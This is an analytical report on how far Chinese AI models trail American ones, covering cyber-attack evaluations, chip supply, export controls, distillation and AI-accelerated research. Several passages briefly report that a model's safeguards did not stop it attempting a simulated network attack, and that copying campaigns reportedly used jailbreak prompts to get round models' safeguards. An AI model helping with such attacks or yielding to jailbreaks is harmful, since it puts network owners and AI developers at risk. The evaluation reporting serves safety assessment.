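The second test was The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The full attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 got to step 17 on average and the best American models to step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, compared with six and seven out of ten for the two strongest American models. K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying. The simulated network had no defenders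 and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a well-run company would be a harder target.

The results were preliminary. Moonshot had not yet released the weights, and the way it hosted K3 limited which tests the institutes could run, so they based K3's overall cyber score on ExploitBench alone. They also switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full capabilities. An ordinary customer of Anthropic or OpenAI would have got much less help with an exploit than you would expect from the 76.2% score.

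### How a top-ranked model can be bad at exploits

By October the general index from Artificial Analysis combined ten tests, in areas such as office work, programming, science questions and long documents. None of them involved writing an exploit, so a model could reach third place without being able to write one.

Exploits are also unforgiving, because each step depends on the one before. Suppose an attack has 20 steps. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time will finish about two attempts in three, while a model that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish about one in eight. On a test of single steps these two models would look similar. (Real steps differ in difficulty and a model can sometimes recover from a mistake, so this only shows the direction of the effect.)

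In April, the leading American models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had also made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that UK AISI had ever recorded. After jumps that large, a model only a few months behind will score much lower, which is why scores of 32% and 76% are compatible with a lag of only four to seven months.

Lack of practice is probably the main reason, as Moonshot may have focused K3's post-training mainly on office software and web pages. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested distillation as another possible reason. This is plausible because safeguards on American models block much exploit work, so a lab that trained on those models' outputs would get few good examples of it.

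Kimi K3.1 Pro, released three months after K3, supports the practice explanation. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier 2026), Moonshot built it on the same base as K3 and mainly changed the post-training, using much more reinforcement learning (which rewards successful attempts). In the Artificial Analysis results that Franzen collected, K3.1 Pro scored 67% on a test of command-line work, up from K3's 13%, and 64% on a group of cybersecurity tests, up from 41%. It gained only 5 points on hard academic questions and 2 on research-level physics. If K3's weakness in hacking had come from its pretraining, the extra practice should have helped much less.

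### From October to December 2026

When K3.1 Pro launched on 23 October, no model with promised open weights had ever come closer to the top of a general ranking. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* gives it a score of 55, fourth among 215 models. Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Claude Opus 5.5 had 58, and that Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon had 53 each.

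By 4 December K3.1 Pro's score had fallen to between 46 and 47, which was 11 to 12 points behind the leading closed models, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). The gap had widened because Artificial Analysis had moved to a new version of its index and because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all released stronger models in November, though it is hard to tell how much each contributed. A new version of the index can lower scores substantially. The original K3 scored 57 in July and 44 in October. By comparison, Moonshot took three months to improve on K3 by 11 points with K3.1 Pro, as measured on the October version.

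EconoTimes also reported that K3.1 Pro had reached the level of a proprietary American model "within 93 days", according to the Progress Index v1. The article names neither the index's publisher nor the American model, so the figure deserves little weight. If the count ends at K3.1 Pro's launch, the American model came out around 22 July. According to the same index, Amazon took 177 days to reach the level of Claude Fable 5. The two figures may use different models for comparison, but most American companies are also behind the frontier.

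The evidence on hacking is better. On 23 October, the day K3.1 Pro came out, Mantell and Stewart (2026) estimated in *The Epoch Brief* that the best open-weight model matched the top closed models from six to seven months earlier, though their estimate almost certainly did not include K3.1 Pro. On 8 December, UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported results from three new simulated networks with stronger defences. K3.1 Pro did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, which dates from June, so it was four to five months behind. Neither model completed the hardest network. UK AISI concluded that the gap had broadly held since July, while the hacking ability available to anyone with enough hardware had risen.

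According to Maier, Moonshot measured K3.1 Pro's ability to write working exploits and reduced it before releasing the weights. The British result suggests that this reduction did not stop the model from chaining together a long attack.

Other new Chinese models have been tested less. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash-1017 scored 57% on the cybersecurity tests, a good result for a much smaller model than K3.1 Pro, which scored 64%. When Alibaba unveiled Qwen3.8 Max in July, it claimed the model was second only to Fable 5, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI innovations like Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8 Max*. On one set of professional tasks in Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, Qwen3.8 Max scored 20.3% and GLM-5.3 scored 21.4%, close to the 22% scored by OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. Kimi K3 scored only 13.4%, though it had been nearly level with the leading American models in July's general ranking, and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 6.9%.

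### The estimates side by side

| Date | Who | What they measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | METR | Length of software task, DeepSeek models | Level with late-2024 frontier |
| 2023 to 2025 | Epoch AI | General index, best Chinese models | 7 months on average (4 to 14) |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek | Its own view of V4 Pro | 3 to 6 months |
| May 2026 | CAISI | Nine tests in five areas, V4 Pro | About 8 months |
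| June 2026 | David Sacks | Personal judgement | 6 to 9 months |
| July 2026 | Ryan Fedasiuk | Public rankings, Kimi K3 | "A matter of weeks" |
| July 2026 | scaling01 | Epoch's index, Kimi K3 | About 5 months |
| July 2026 | UK AISI | Hacking, GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| July 2026 | UK AISI and CAISI | Exploit writing, Kimi K3 | 32.2% against 76.2% |
| October 2026 | Mantell and Stewart | Hacking, best open-weight model | 6 to 7 months |
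| December 2026 | EconoTimes | Progress Index v1, K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| December 2026 | EconoTimes | Artificial Analysis index, K3.1 Pro | 11 to 12 points |
| December 2026 | UK AISI | New simulated networks, K3.1 Pro | 4 to 5 months |

Much of the spread in results comes from the kind of work being tested. Chinese models are closest to US models on mathematics, web design and routine office software, and furthest behind on new puzzles, long hacking jobs and unpublished programming tasks. This pattern could arise because Chinese labs train hardest on the tasks that customers and public rankings reward, or because their models have seen more of the public test questions. The two explanations cannot be distinguished from the scores alone.

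The size of the gap also depends on when it is measured. Fedasiuk wrote just after a big Chinese release, when the gap is smallest, and the December deficit on the Artificial Analysis index followed three big American releases. Averages over a year or more, like Epoch's, are probably a better basis for policy.

The Decoder remarked that CAISI, which did the testing, "likely has its own political agenda". CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which also administers the chip export controls, and a large American lead makes those controls look successful. The suspicion is reasonable, though the incentive could also be the opposite, since officials who want tighter controls have a reason to make Chinese models look threatening.

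CAISI's conduct is a better guide to its reliability than its motives, and most of that conduct counts in its favour. It committed to its list of benchmarks before seeing the results. It ran V4 Pro with DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced DeepSeek's own GPQA-Diamond score to check that its test setup worked. It also published findings favourable to V4 Pro, such as its mathematics scores and low cost.

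CAISI's eight-month estimate depends heavily on three tests, two of which CAISI put together itself. Outsiders can't check one of these, PortBench, for mistakes or for a bias towards American models until CAISI releases it. But V4 Pro did just as badly on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which CAISI did not write. Evidence from outside CAISI also shows a lag. The British institute's own tests put the best open-weight models four to seven months behind, and Epoch, which is not part of any government, found a lag of six to seven months on hacking.

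## What keeps the gap at its present size

On most tests the best Chinese models are only four to eight months behind the best American ones, although their developers have perhaps a tenth of the compute of the leading American labs. The shortage of chips slows them down, but copying a leader takes fewer resources than leading, and Chinese engineers have become good at saving compute. These pressures have roughly balanced since 2023, though new American restrictions could now change that.

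### How much compute each side has

Analysts often count compute in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the arithmetic speed of an H100, an Nvidia chip that began shipping in 2022. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that all the chips Chinese companies could use, at home or abroad, total about 2.8 million H100-equivalents.

| Where the chips came from | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
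|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled into China | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1.3 million |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Rented in data centres abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |

The figure for legal purchases is the most reliable, because the sellers are listed companies that publish accounts. Rented chips are the largest category and the least certain. A second ChinaTalk writer estimated the total from the compute needed to train and run China's models and got almost the same result, but the ranges are so wide that the agreement may be partly luck.

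ChinaTalk put China's share at 14% of about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide. Other estimates are lower, mostly because they exclude some chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* counts chips by location, so it excludes those that Chinese companies rent abroad. It finds that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Epoch AI also estimated that Chinese companies owned just over 5% at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips, and that their share had been falling.

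A country's total compute is a poor guide to how much a single lab can use. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as Zhipu (Z.ai) and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, combined. There is a similar gap between individual data centres. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia holds the equivalent of about 81,000 H100s. That is 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre.

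### Huawei's chips and the memory shortage

China would need to make its own chips to end the shortage, and Huawei is by far its biggest producer. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are much faster, so Huawei's output would provide 880,000 H100-equivalents of compute and Nvidia's 23 million. Huawei's most powerful chip, the Ascend 950, does arithmetic at about half the speed of the four-year-old H100.

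One cause is that export controls keep the most advanced machines for printing circuits onto silicon out of China. SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, can fit 113 million transistors onto a square millimetre, while Taiwan's TSMC will fit about 224 million onto the same area in Nvidia's new Rubin chips.

The more urgent problem is high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million foreign stacks before the United States restricted sales in December 2024, and Epoch expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Only about 240,000 of this year's 1.5 million Huawei chips will have Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese memory alone, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if it smuggled in ten times as much memory as Chinese factories could supply that year,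 its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

Software makes the position worse than these figures suggest. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei chips but could not complete a training run, even after Huawei sent engineers to help, and it went back to Nvidia chips.

Huawei's chips do better at running finished models. Running a model often depends more on memory speed than on arithmetic, and by Epoch's rough price estimates, the better version of the Ascend 950 offers as much memory speed per dollar as Nvidia's B300. Huawei also plans to connect up to 8,192 chips in a single system, which partly makes up for each chip's weakness. A Chinese lab could therefore serve its users on Huawei chips and keep its Nvidia chips for training.

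The Chinese food delivery company Meituan goes further, saying that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines this claim. If it is true, large training runs are possible without Nvidia, though parameter count alone doesn't make a model good. TrendForce (2026), a market research firm, expects domestic suppliers to take nearly 90% of China's high-end AI chip market this year. That share wouldn't prove self-sufficiency, since they could reach it mainly because their strongest competitor can barely sell in China.

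### What a lab gives up when chips are short

The final training run is a small part of a lab's compute budget. Epoch AI found that most of the budget goes to experiments, including smaller training runs that test whether a new idea works and keeps working as models grow. A lab with a tenth of the compute must test fewer ideas, or test them at a smaller scale and risk being wrong about whether they work at a larger one. Interconnects reported that researchers at Moonshot were shocked by the half-joking suggestion that an average OpenAI researcher might have a few thousand H100s to work with.

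Serving users requires the same chips. Even when compressed, Kimi K3 is too large for one of Nvidia's standard B200 servers, according to The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*. Dean Ball, a strategist at OpenAI, thinks Chinese labs publish their weights partly because they lack serving capacity and other companies can then run the models. He works for a competitor, but his explanation is consistent with Moonshot's pause in new subscriptions.

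Fewer customers also means less money for chips. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. So part of the compute gap would probably remain even if the export controls ended.

### How labs with less compute keep up

A method that makes training twice as efficient doesn't change the gap if both sides use it. Epoch AI therefore asks whether each way of saving compute helps poorer labs more than richer ones.

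Chinese labs can invent better methods, and scarce compute gives them a reason to try risky ideas that use less of it. DeepSeek has produced several that other labs respect, and Moonshot reported that K3's design and training were about 2.5 times as efficient as K2's. But canceling a tenfold compute disadvantage would take two and a half improvements of that size, and would work only if American labs matched none of them. That is unlikely, because American labs run more experiments and pay researchers more. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Google and OpenAI also came up with the biggest advances, including reasoning models.

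Ideas also spread from the leaders through gossip, job moves and published clues. The most valuable clue is often that something is possible. A small academic team came fairly close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months and before the company had published the details. Several labs built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one, sometimes with several times less compute.

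Epoch doubts that this makes up for a tenfold gap. Even a lab that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months for a training run, and the leader would move on in that time. US labs also learn from Chinese labs, especially when the Chinese labs publish their models. MiniMax and Zhipu still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, which would make little sense if they could just copy other labs' results.

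Distillation, by contrast, helps the lab with the weaker model far more. Epoch tentatively estimates that it can reduce the compute needed by several times, but probably not by ten. One piece of evidence is Olmo 3, an open model that beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Its developers also used other methods, so distillation presumably accounts for only part of that reduction.

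The lag has been so stable partly because a lab has less left to copy as it catches up, so it must run more of its own experiments, which cost more than copying.

### What distillation can transfer

In the original form of distillation, a student model learns from the probabilities a teacher model assigns to every possible next token. A customer who uses a model over the internet usually sees only its text. Training on that text still works well, because a strong model can produce millions of good answers with the reasoning written out, which serve as worked examples for the student.

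DeepSeek used R1 as the teacher to train several smaller Qwen models from Alibaba on about 800,000 examples, or four billion tokens. The 32-billion-parameter version scored 94% on a set of mathematics problems and 62% on hard science questions, compared with 97% and 72% for R1. The smallest version, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 84% in mathematics but only 34% in science, where random guessing would score 25%. A small network can apparently learn a problem-solving method more easily than it can store a large body of knowledge.

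Distillation also does not give a lab everything it needs to build the next model. Strong reasoning across many kinds of task usually requires reinforcement learning, and the lab must build the training environments and run that training itself. A lab also cannot distil a model that its owner keeps private or offers only to selected customers.

### The accusations and the Chinese replies

On 23 April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, sent federal agencies a memo that accused mostly China-based groups of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to copy American models. He wrote that they avoided detection by using proxy accounts and got round the models' safeguards with prompts known as jailbreaks, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Kratsios also acknowledged that the copies lack the full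 capabilities of the originals, the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reported. The memo committed the government to sharing information with companies and coordinating their defences. A day earlier, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had advanced a bill that would authorize sanctions, as Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* describes.

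The most detailed public evidence came from Anthropic, which said that DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot had created 24,000 fraudulent accounts and held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to The Next Web. OpenAI had accused DeepSeek in February of distilling its models.

According to Epoch AI, MiniMax was behind at least 10 million of those exchanges. If each averaged 10,000 tokens, which is a guess, they would total 100 billion tokens, or 25 times what DeepSeek used to train its small Qwen models. MiniMax's share would leave about six million exchanges for DeepSeek and Moonshot together, so the companies with the stronger models seem to have taken less. Anthropic can tell from its records that somebody asked Claude a suspicious number of questions, but not how much better the resulting models became. Outsiders can't check those records, and Anthropic competes with the companies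 it accuses.

A commentary from an AI governance centre at Fudan University in Shanghai goes further than Beijing's denial, arguing that the Americans turned a technical dispute into policy because they are uneasy about China's progress, especially its open models. That may well be true, but it only addresses American motives and doesn't explain the 24,000 accounts.

The best evidence that distillation matters to a leading Chinese lab came from the Chinese side in November, when Z.ai missed the planned release of its next flagship model, GLM-5.5. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that increasingly effective safeguards against distillation were part of the reason (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, carried by The Business Times, 2026). If this single anonymous source is right, distillation contributed more to Z.ai's models than Interconnects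 thought it had to Kimi K3.

### Chips rented abroad

When the chip controls began in October 2022, they limited what companies could ship to China, but for years Chinese labs could still rent the same chips elsewhere. In May 2026, new US guidance made clear that chips for Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries also needed a licence, as the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) explained. Chinese labs could still legally rent chips from other companies. Hess (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds* that Moonshot was still looking for Nvidia chips in European data centres in early November.

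A US rule that took effect on 19 November was meant to close this route. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export control bureau, said the aim was to stop companies from using remote access to get round the limits on shipments. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out how it works:

- An exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or a parent in China.
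- The threshold is 12 million units of processing performance, which works out at roughly 760 H100s. Linked data centres count as one, so an operator cannot stay below it by spreading a customer across several sites.
- Data centres that already exceed the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or face future export restrictions.
- Most advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need a licence whoever the customer is, with an exception for qualifying American companies.

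Developers train frontier models on tens of thousands of chips, so a threshold of 760 chips would cover any serious training run. The rule requires licences rather than banning the business outright, so its effect depends largely on how many the department grants. Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal for Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia the week the United States announced the rule, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*.

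The Business Times reported that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas compute. This forecast suggests that Chinese labs can use distant data centres for large training runs, which ChinaTalk had doubted because of connection delays. During training, the heavy data traffic is between chips in the same building, so their distance from the researchers matters much less.

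A longer interval between releases would increase the lag substantially. Suppose a Chinese model comes out four months behind the frontier and nothing better replaces it until the next release. If that release comes six months later, the lag will grow to ten months and average seven; if it comes a year later, the lag will grow to sixteen months and average ten. Releases from rival labs and smaller updates such as K3.1 Pro would limit some of this growth.

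### Are the controls failing or working?

Kimi K3, a model from a company of about 300 people, came third in a leading ranking. A week before its release, the research firm SemiAnalysis had written that Chinese labs were "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier". K3 seemed to refute the assumption that computing power determines capability. According to The Decoder, Anika Somaia of Google DeepMind argued that the export controls and the American investment boom both rest on that assumption.

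The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), by contrast, expects China's chip shortage to get worse as demand grows, and argues that looser controls would help Chinese labs close the gap. On this view, China is still months behind the US because of the controls.

The claim that controls are failing has two versions, which lead to opposite policies. One is that compute matters less than people thought, so even strict controls will achieve little. The other is that compute matters a great deal but Chinese labs got hold of it anyway, so stricter controls should work. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, gave some support to both. He credited Moonshot's talent with making up for much of its lack of compute, and pointed out that Chinese companies could easily rent chips abroad.

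Chinese labs would probably lag even without export controls, because they have less revenue and pay their researchers less than US labs do. This makes it harder to show that the controls are working. China's own policy also contributes to the chip shortage. According to TrendForce, China has restricted imports of Nvidia's H200 while encouraging companies to buy domestic chips.

The evidence so far best fits the view that compute matters and that the export controls leaked. Chinese labs were renting about a million H100-equivalents. *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4* (Chen, 2026) reports that Moonshot was already seeking more Blackwell chips in July for K4, which will be much larger than K3. Moonshot would not have sought chips on two continents if it could reach the frontier through efficiency alone. Still, K3 came closer to the frontier than a tenfold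 compute gap would suggest, so efficiency clearly matters too.

It would help to know how much compute K3 took and where Moonshot got it. If the total was a small fraction of what American labs used for similar models, compute matters less than the designers of the controls assumed. If Moonshot trained K3 on a large rented cluster, the model is evidence of a loophole in the controls. A near-frontier model trained entirely on Chinese chips would be stronger evidence against the controls than K3 is.

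The November rule will also test whether the controls affect the lag. If new Chinese models in late 2027 are still four to eight months behind on unpublished benchmarks after a year without rented chips, the controls have little effect, but if the lag has grown to a year or more, they probably do matter. The result will be hard to interpret because American labs are speeding up and blocking distillation at the same time. Comparing Chinese labs that relied heavily on overseas chips with those that did not would be more informative, since the other changes should affect both groups.

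### Where the gap may go next

In April Epoch AI thought the gap was unlikely to narrow much in the next two to three years, because of export controls and the difficulty of making more chips in China. It was much less sure about the longer run. Tang Jie of Zhipu has said that the gap may be widening. Interconnects gives more weight to the possibility of an outright Chinese lead because of K3, but still expects American companies to make the best models.

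Compute forecasts mostly favour the United States. Epoch AI found in May that Anthropic and OpenAI have been adding compute faster than the world as a whole. It also calculates that Huawei might make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030 in an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory production. That would be a huge increase, but less than a fifth of what Nvidia may produce in 2028.

Washington could change this faster than Huawei can. In January the Commerce Department moved H200 exports to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, according to Baker McKenzie. By then Chinese buyers had reportedly ordered more than two million of the chips. IFP, a Washington think tank, equates that to the compute of one lab the size of OpenAI. An H200 does arithmetic about as fast as an H100, so those orders would add about 70% to ChinaTalk's total. In August TrendForce still thought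 it highly uncertain whether shipments would get through.

These forecasts mostly assume that people do the research. Epoch notes that the companies with the most compute can run more copies of the best models to speed up their own work, which could widen the capability gap even if the compute gap stayed the same.

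## How automated AI research changes what a lead means

Until recently, a lab's supply of chips limited how many ideas its researchers could test. As AI systems take over research, that supply also determines how many AI researchers the lab can run, so a country with most of the world's chips could widen its lead faster than before. How much faster depends on how strongly each improvement in AI speeds up the next one.

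### From better models to more researchers

A lab starts the loop by giving AI agents research tasks, such as writing code, repairing failed training runs and testing changes to a model's design. Some of that work leads to a more capable model, or to a cheaper way of running one. The lab then uses the new model for its agents, which finish more of the tasks, faster and with less help, so the next improvement comes sooner.

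*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) examines whether this loop could compress years of progress into months. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, are among the co-authors. The paper concentrates on software because a lab can use an improved model almost at once, whereas better chips take years of manufacturing and construction.

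They also estimate how large an automated workforce could be. OpenAI can generate roughly 10 trillion tokens a day, and in one set of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens on runs of up to eight hours. If 500,000 tokens counts as a researcher's working day, OpenAI's chips could do the work of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, while frontier companies now employ thousands. The estimate assumes that AI researchers are as good as human experts, that they cost no more to run than today's models, and that no chips are used to serve customers.

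On the same assumptions, a lab with a tenth of the compute would have a tenth of the automated workforce. Chinese labs have partly made up for scarce chips with good engineers. That would help them less if their American rivals could run millions of AI engineers.

### When progress speeds up and when it fades

Chan and colleagues take their growth equation from economists who study innovation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

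A is the quality of the software, roughly how much capability a lab gets from a fixed amount of compute. E is the amount of effective research labour, human or automated. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of software quality, E^λ / A^β. More labour raises the growth rate, and λ sets by how much. Past progress lowers it, because researchers find the easy ideas first, and β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find.

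When people do the research, E grows only as fast as the lab can hire. If AI did all the research, E would grow in step with A, because software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many automated researchers on the same chips. The growth rate would then be a constant times A^(λ−β), which rises as the software improves if λ is larger than β. This is the same as r = λ/β being greater than 1, where r is what economists call the returns to research effort.

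| r | Example values | Time for each doubling of software quality |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | λ = 0.8, β = 1 | 15% longer than the doubling before |
| 1 | λ = 1, β = 1 | Always the same |
| 1.39 | λ = 1.40, β = 1.01 | 24% shorter than the doubling before |

The last row uses averages from a 2025 study by Ho and Whitfill, who estimated r from the history of three subfields of AI. Software improvements currently double training efficiency about every 4.5 months. Chan and colleagues calculate that, at these values, each doubling would take 76% as long as the last. After about a year and a half, progress would be ten times faster, so progress that now takes a year would take five weeks.

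That calculation is less certain than its precise figures make it look. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r run from 1.2 to 1.9, but in two of the three subfields the 90% range extends well below 1, in one case down to 0.38. Their data also come from years when compute was growing quickly, so some of the progress they credit to researchers may have come from more chips. In that case, r would be lower for a lab with a fixed supply of chips. However, most estimates leave out post-training improvements, which would raise r. Economists have mostly checked equations like this one against growth of a few per cent a year, so nobody knows whether it holds at ten times today's pace. Eventually r must fall below 1, because software can't improve forever.

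### What could hold the loop back

Automated researchers would still need chips to test their ideas. Chan and colleagues report that if useful experiments must grow in proportion to frontier training runs, the limited data suggest that software alone could not produce an intelligence explosion. Software alone might be enough if researchers can learn what they need from small experiments, but the evidence doesn't show which is true.

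In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates that a lab might need ten times the labour to double its overall progress for several months. She assumes that labour and experiment compute contribute equally to software progress, so software progress rises with the square root of labour. Ten times the labour on the same chips then gives only about three times the software progress. Overall progress also depends on how fast the lab adds training compute, which AI coders do little to change. She therefore estimates that doubling overall progress requires software to improve two to three times as fast, which takes four to nine times the labour. The figure of ten allows for ideas getting harder to find over those months.

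Human judgement could be a bottleneck too. Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and much of coding, but it may take months to learn whether a research direction was worth choosing. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But judgement is hard to separate from technical skill. IFP describes a project on an open problem in AI safety in which Anthropic's models improved performance by 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers who had about the same time. The models were probably helped by having a score to aim at.

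Training also takes time, and a three-month run will not finish in a week however many capable agents a lab has. A lab can partly get around this by improving an existing model through post-training or by finding methods that need less training. Chan and colleagues cite projections that the internet will not supply enough new text to sustain even the current pace after 2028, so labs depend increasingly on data that models produce and programs check.

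### What OpenAI and Anthropic have measured

In September, OpenAI published *Research acceleration* (2026), the most detailed account of its own use of agents. It reports that by mid-August, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for each day a person worked in OpenAI's research organisation. Before June, agents had run for less total time than people worked. The median researcher was using more than $600 of tokens a day at the prices customers pay, and the top tenth more than $7,000.

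These figures count effort, so an agent that spends eight hours on a mistake adds as much to the total as one that finds a better training method in the same time. OpenAI also reports that researchers were running more experiments than at any time since it began counting in January 2025, but its compute supply had grown a lot over the same period.

In the same data, the agents still relied on people. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and high-level planning accounted for very little of the agents' output. OpenAI says it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks lasting a few days under direction. It also says it is making strong progress towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

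OpenAI's figures also suggest that restricting one model need not slow a lab down much. In August the company moved its Astra model into more secure systems because of early signs that it might have critical hacking abilities. In the training work that OpenAI analysed, the chips assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59% over the following week, but other models took up about 85% of the difference.

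Anthropic let a small team from METR measure how much faster its research was going. The team spent eleven weeks there from August to October, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data on models, compute and staffing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

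The estimate comes mainly from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, where scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowered the figure to 1.4. The lower figure could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are. IFP notes that Epoch's independent tests showed no recent speed-up in AI capabilities as of August.

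*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop a further speed-up over the next year. Anthropic's staff say informally that internal models make them about twelve times as productive, though people are poor judges of their own productivity. Cotra estimates that doubling overall progress would require roughly that large a gain.

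The 80% figure would be easier to trust if Anthropic had not redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the unredacted version, still thinks Anthropic has crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration". That threshold requires progress to be twice as fast as before, plausibly because of AI. Anthropic told investors in November only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

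### Longer tasks and lower loss

METR measures AI progress from outside the labs using time horizons, the lengths of task that models complete half the time. In the data behind *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), these horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and they now double about every 3.6 months. In November, Kinniment and colleagues found that public models reached up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers, up from about an hour in March 2025. If the current pace held, models would manage a task that takes a person a month of full-time work by about September 2027.

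Timing people on long tasks is expensive, however. As of January, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks longer than eight hours and had estimated the rest. It also found that the trend depends somewhat on the mix of tasks. A 50% chance of success is also a low bar for an agent whose work nobody is checking.

Pretraining loss, a more basic measure, is how badly a model predicts unseen text before any post-training. OpenAI published this figure for 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, tested on code from its own software. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast.

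Automated research is one possible cause of the bend in the line, but ordinary human research could also explain it. In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong commenter gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of human research all at once. The model that OpenAI's president described in those terms came out around March, close to the bend. If gw is right, the loss should soon return to a gentler slope.

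It is also odd that the general capability indexes show no matching break. METR researchers have suggested, only as a hypothesis, that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). For now the loss data show that something changed at OpenAI in early 2026, but they provide little evidence about whether AI caused the change.

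### Forecasts and doubts

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, now expects advanced AI much earlier than it did before METR's Anthropic study. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that AI is making Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast, five months ahead of when their *AI 2027* scenario reached that level. All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. They define this as roughly the point where a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. Before the study, even the most bullish of them put the chance of reaching that point before 2029 at only 50%.

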